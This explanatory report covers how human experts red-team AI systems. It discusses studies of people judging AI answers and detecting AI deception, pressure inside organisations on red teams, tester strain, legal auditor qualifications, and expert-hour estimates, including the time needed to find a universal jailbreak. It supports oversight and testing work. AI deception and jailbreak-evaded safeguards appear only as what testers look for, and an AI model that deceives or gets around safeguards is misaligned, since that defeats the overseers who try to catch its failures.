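In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI help on a much wider range of questions. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions that tested their knowledge and their ability to check facts, read long texts and detect deception. The majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. People beat the model on only one of the eight sets of questions, a deception test, by one question out of 60.

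The researchers then combined the two, using the model's answer when it was confident and people's answers when it wasn't. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more right answers in 952. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The method missed most of that gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

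Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People had mostly learned to agree with the model, which does little to help an overseer catch its mistakes.

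Splitting questions into smaller parts and giving people the parts the model was unsure of helped them with reading and fact-checking, but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the parts covered the topic of a conversation and not whether the AI was being deceptive. The deception result rests on at most about 30 questions. None of the participants was chosen for skill at red teaming, so an expert might benefit more from the same help.

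The kind of help an AI gives seems to affect how accurately people judge claims. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people only the evidence an AI had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on claims the AI had judged wrongly. Other forms of help led people to rely on the AI too much, so their losses when it was wrong offset their gains when it was right.

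People can also catch an AI's mistakes in some kinds of work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with AI help generally did better than either the AI alone or unassisted reviewers. They accepted some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, possibly because a reviewer can check legal requirements against the case documents. A participant looking for deception has nothing comparable to check.

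Ines might therefore do better with an assistant that shows the shop's refund policy next to each reply than with one that tells her whether the reply is misleading. She could read the policy and decide for herself. Seeing the policy would not help her with failures that no policy covers.

### Red teams inside organisations

Even a skilled red teamer may have little say in what to test or what happens afterwards. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it at technology companies, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had done this work for less than a year.

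In companies, red teamers often didn't choose which failures to look for. One domain expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce any of them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant. A red teamer in such companies could do excellent work on the harms they were assigned and never get the chance to look for others.

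Testing also tended to come late, after developers had built the product and a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One team testing weather software found that it could pause the sensors that fed the AI. Managers at first thought the team's fake disaster reports might be good publicity, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another red teamer's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the defenders should be allowed to win. Both teams had found out how a system failed, but oversight failed afterwards, when managers interfered with the testing.

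Working closely with developers also had a drawback. One interviewee thought that red teamers who knew how a model had been trained looked for flaws where its developers had already considered them. This is a reason to bring in outsiders, even if they need longer to learn about the system.

Most of the interviewees hoped for good automated tools but didn't trust the ones they had, which they found inaccurate or badly suited to their work. They may have been right about those tools, and better ones have appeared since. One interviewee had already used ChatGPT to produce many variations of a piece of misinformation, and the red team then began to lead exercises that the defenders had led before.

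Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and personal recommendations, so the results don't show how common any of these problems are, in China or elsewhere.

### Strain and people who leave

Red teamers often have to read or look at disturbing material for hours. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support, and workers looked after each other or kept quiet. Images and videos were especially hard on people, as was the repetitive work of labelling them.

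At one company, men who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. The interviewee who described this had been introduced to the team by a colleague who resigned before she joined. He said the work had affected his sex life. Such accounts show that strain can drive people away, but not how many leave or how soon.

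If much of the skill is tacit, a team could lose a lot of it each time a tester leaves. A new tester can reuse a former colleague's saved attacks, but doesn't gain that colleague's sense of which refusals are worth probing further. Small teams are particularly vulnerable to this loss. One of the red teams consisted of four part-time interns, and in another project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side.

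Automation could spare people much of this exposure, since a program can screen the worst replies and show a person only a few. But as one interviewee pointed out, somebody has to label harmful material to train such a program. The labellers are then exposed instead, and they may work for a contractor and get even less support.

In April 2026, researchers and practitioners held a workshop on these problems at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*. They say that AI use has grown faster than the means to test it responsibly, and they proposed to work on shared libraries of test scenarios and on ways to check automated judgments against experts' judgments. They reported no evidence that these measures protect testers or improve their work.

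### What the law counts as qualified

Laws are starting to create demand for outside testers and auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

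The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. The law does not specify a degree, licence or test. The audit covers whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, so an auditor could complete it without attacking a model. The law may increase demand for red teamers indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

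Illinois's frontier AI law requires audits, unlike similar laws in California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of suitable auditors at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits. The law firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now.

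The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is more specific. Developers who sign it promise that the teams evaluating their models will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. It gives these examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
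- having developed a published evaluation method that experts have reviewed or that many people use;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had less than a year of red-teaming experience, so many of them would have to qualify in some other way.

Signatories must also have outside evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe. If they can't find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days, they may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. A shortage of qualified evaluators would therefore weaken the requirement.

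None of the studies of red teamers discussed so far tested whether a PhD, publications or three years of work predict how many failures a person will find. Research on older trades supports the code's request for two kinds of knowledge. Nielsen's double specialists, who knew both usability and telephone systems, did much better than people who knew only usability. The three-year rule has less support, because length of experience was a poor predictor in most studies of code reviewers and software testers.

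A regulator could instead test applicants on models with planted flaws. The test would need many flaws to separate good auditors from weak ones. Suppose a good auditor finds 60% of such flaws and a weak one 30%, and that finding one flaw doesn't change the chance of finding another. With ten flaws and a pass mark of six, the good auditor would fail 37% of the time and the weak one would pass 5% of the time. With 30 flaws and a pass mark of 14, each of these mistakes would happen less than 5% of the time. The regulator would also have to keep making new flaws, since the old ones would soon become known. Even then, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

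### How many expert hours

If *M* is the number of models tested in a year, *C* the number of categories of harm and *H* the expert hours spent on each category of each model, the total is

hours = *M* × *C* × *H*

Suppose a testing organisation examines 20 models a year for the four main risks in the EU code, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If it spends 40 hours on each risk in each model, it needs 20 × 4 × 40 = 3,200 hours a year. An expert who also writes reports, builds tools and keeps up with new attacks might test for 1,000 hours a year, so the organisation would need 3.2 experts.

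These numbers are only illustrative. The table changes one of them at a time.

| What changes | Range | Hours a year | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 3,200 | 3.2 |
| Models | 10 to 40 | 1,600 to 6,400 | 1.6 to 6.4 |
| Categories | 4 to 8 | 3,200 to 6,400 | 3.2 to 6.4 |
| Hours per category | 7 to 320 | 560 to 25,600 | 0.6 to 25.6 |

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the total, but the hours per category are by far the most uncertain. Seven hours is roughly how long AISI needed to find one universal jailbreak for a well-defended system. The figure of 320 hours is based on two people working full time for 20 business days, an appropriate period for most evaluations under the EU code.

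The range is so wide mainly because one figure is for showing that the safeguards can fail and the other is for showing that they hold. A tester looking for a failure can stop after finding one, but there is no natural point to stop when trying to show that the safeguards hold. AISI's auditors spent 240 hours on five models and still misjudged three of them. The number of experts an organisation needs therefore depends more on how it decides when it has tested enough than on the number of models.

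The number of experts needed also depends on when the models arrive. If four of the 20 arrive in the same month, shortly before release, they need 4 × 4 × 40 = 640 hours of work. Finishing on time would take nearly eight experts at their usual pace of about 83 hours a month, or four if they dropped everything else and tested for 160 hours that month.

Automation changes what people spend their time on, but it may not reduce the total hours. Suppose Ines's program flags 1% of its 100,000 attacks as successful and she takes three minutes to check each one. She would need 50 hours, more than the 40 assumed above for the whole job. If the program flagged 89%, the rate for the AI in Park and colleagues' experiment, she would need 4,450 hours.

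She should also check some of the replies that the program passed as harmless. Reading a random sample of 300 would take 15 hours. If she found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 missed failures among the replies she hadn't read. An organisation that wants to save expert time may gain more from a program that judges replies accurately than from one that writes more attacks.

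### Freeing experts or losing them

People who build automated red teamers expect them to free scarce experts for harder work. If an agent like the one Dheekonda and colleagues describe takes over the engineering, experts can spend that time on unfamiliar systems and unclear cases. The masters in Nosco and colleagues' hacking experiment had a similar role, taking on only what everyone else had failed at.

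But in that experiment, beginners did the easy work, and all of them said they learned something from it. If programs take over the easy work, newcomers may get no chance to become masters. A tester who has only ever approved a program's findings may also be unable to tell when the program has stopped working properly. Han (2026), in a CHI workshop submission, argues that red-teaming tools should draw on what educators know about learning by doing.

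This danger is more serious if checking a machine's attacks takes the same skill as writing them. Software testers can be good at provoking failures and bad at recognising them, which suggests that the two skills are partly separate. If so, Ines could stop writing routine attacks and still judge replies well. But she might find it harder to think of new things to look for, because her best ideas came from reading refusals to her own messages.

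AI help may also teach people to write better attacks. When students in Park and colleagues' experiment had AI suggestions available but wrote their own attacks, 12.9% of these succeeded, compared with 4.4% when no help was available. Several students said the suggestions had shown them how to think about attacks, though six felt they had started to copy the AI's style. But the students who wrote their own attacks despite having help may already have been better at it. About half of the class worked first with help and then without it, so the researchers could check whether these students did better alone than those who had not yet had help.

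All of this happened within a single class, and skill could fade over months without anyone noticing. An organisation could watch for this by mixing in replies whose correct verdict is already known with the ones its experts check. If Ines received 50 of these among every 1,000 flagged replies, and recorded her own verdict before seeing the program's, she would spend an extra two and a half hours per category, or 200 hours a year across 20 models and four categories. She would get regular practice at judging for herself, and her employer would learn how often she is wrong.
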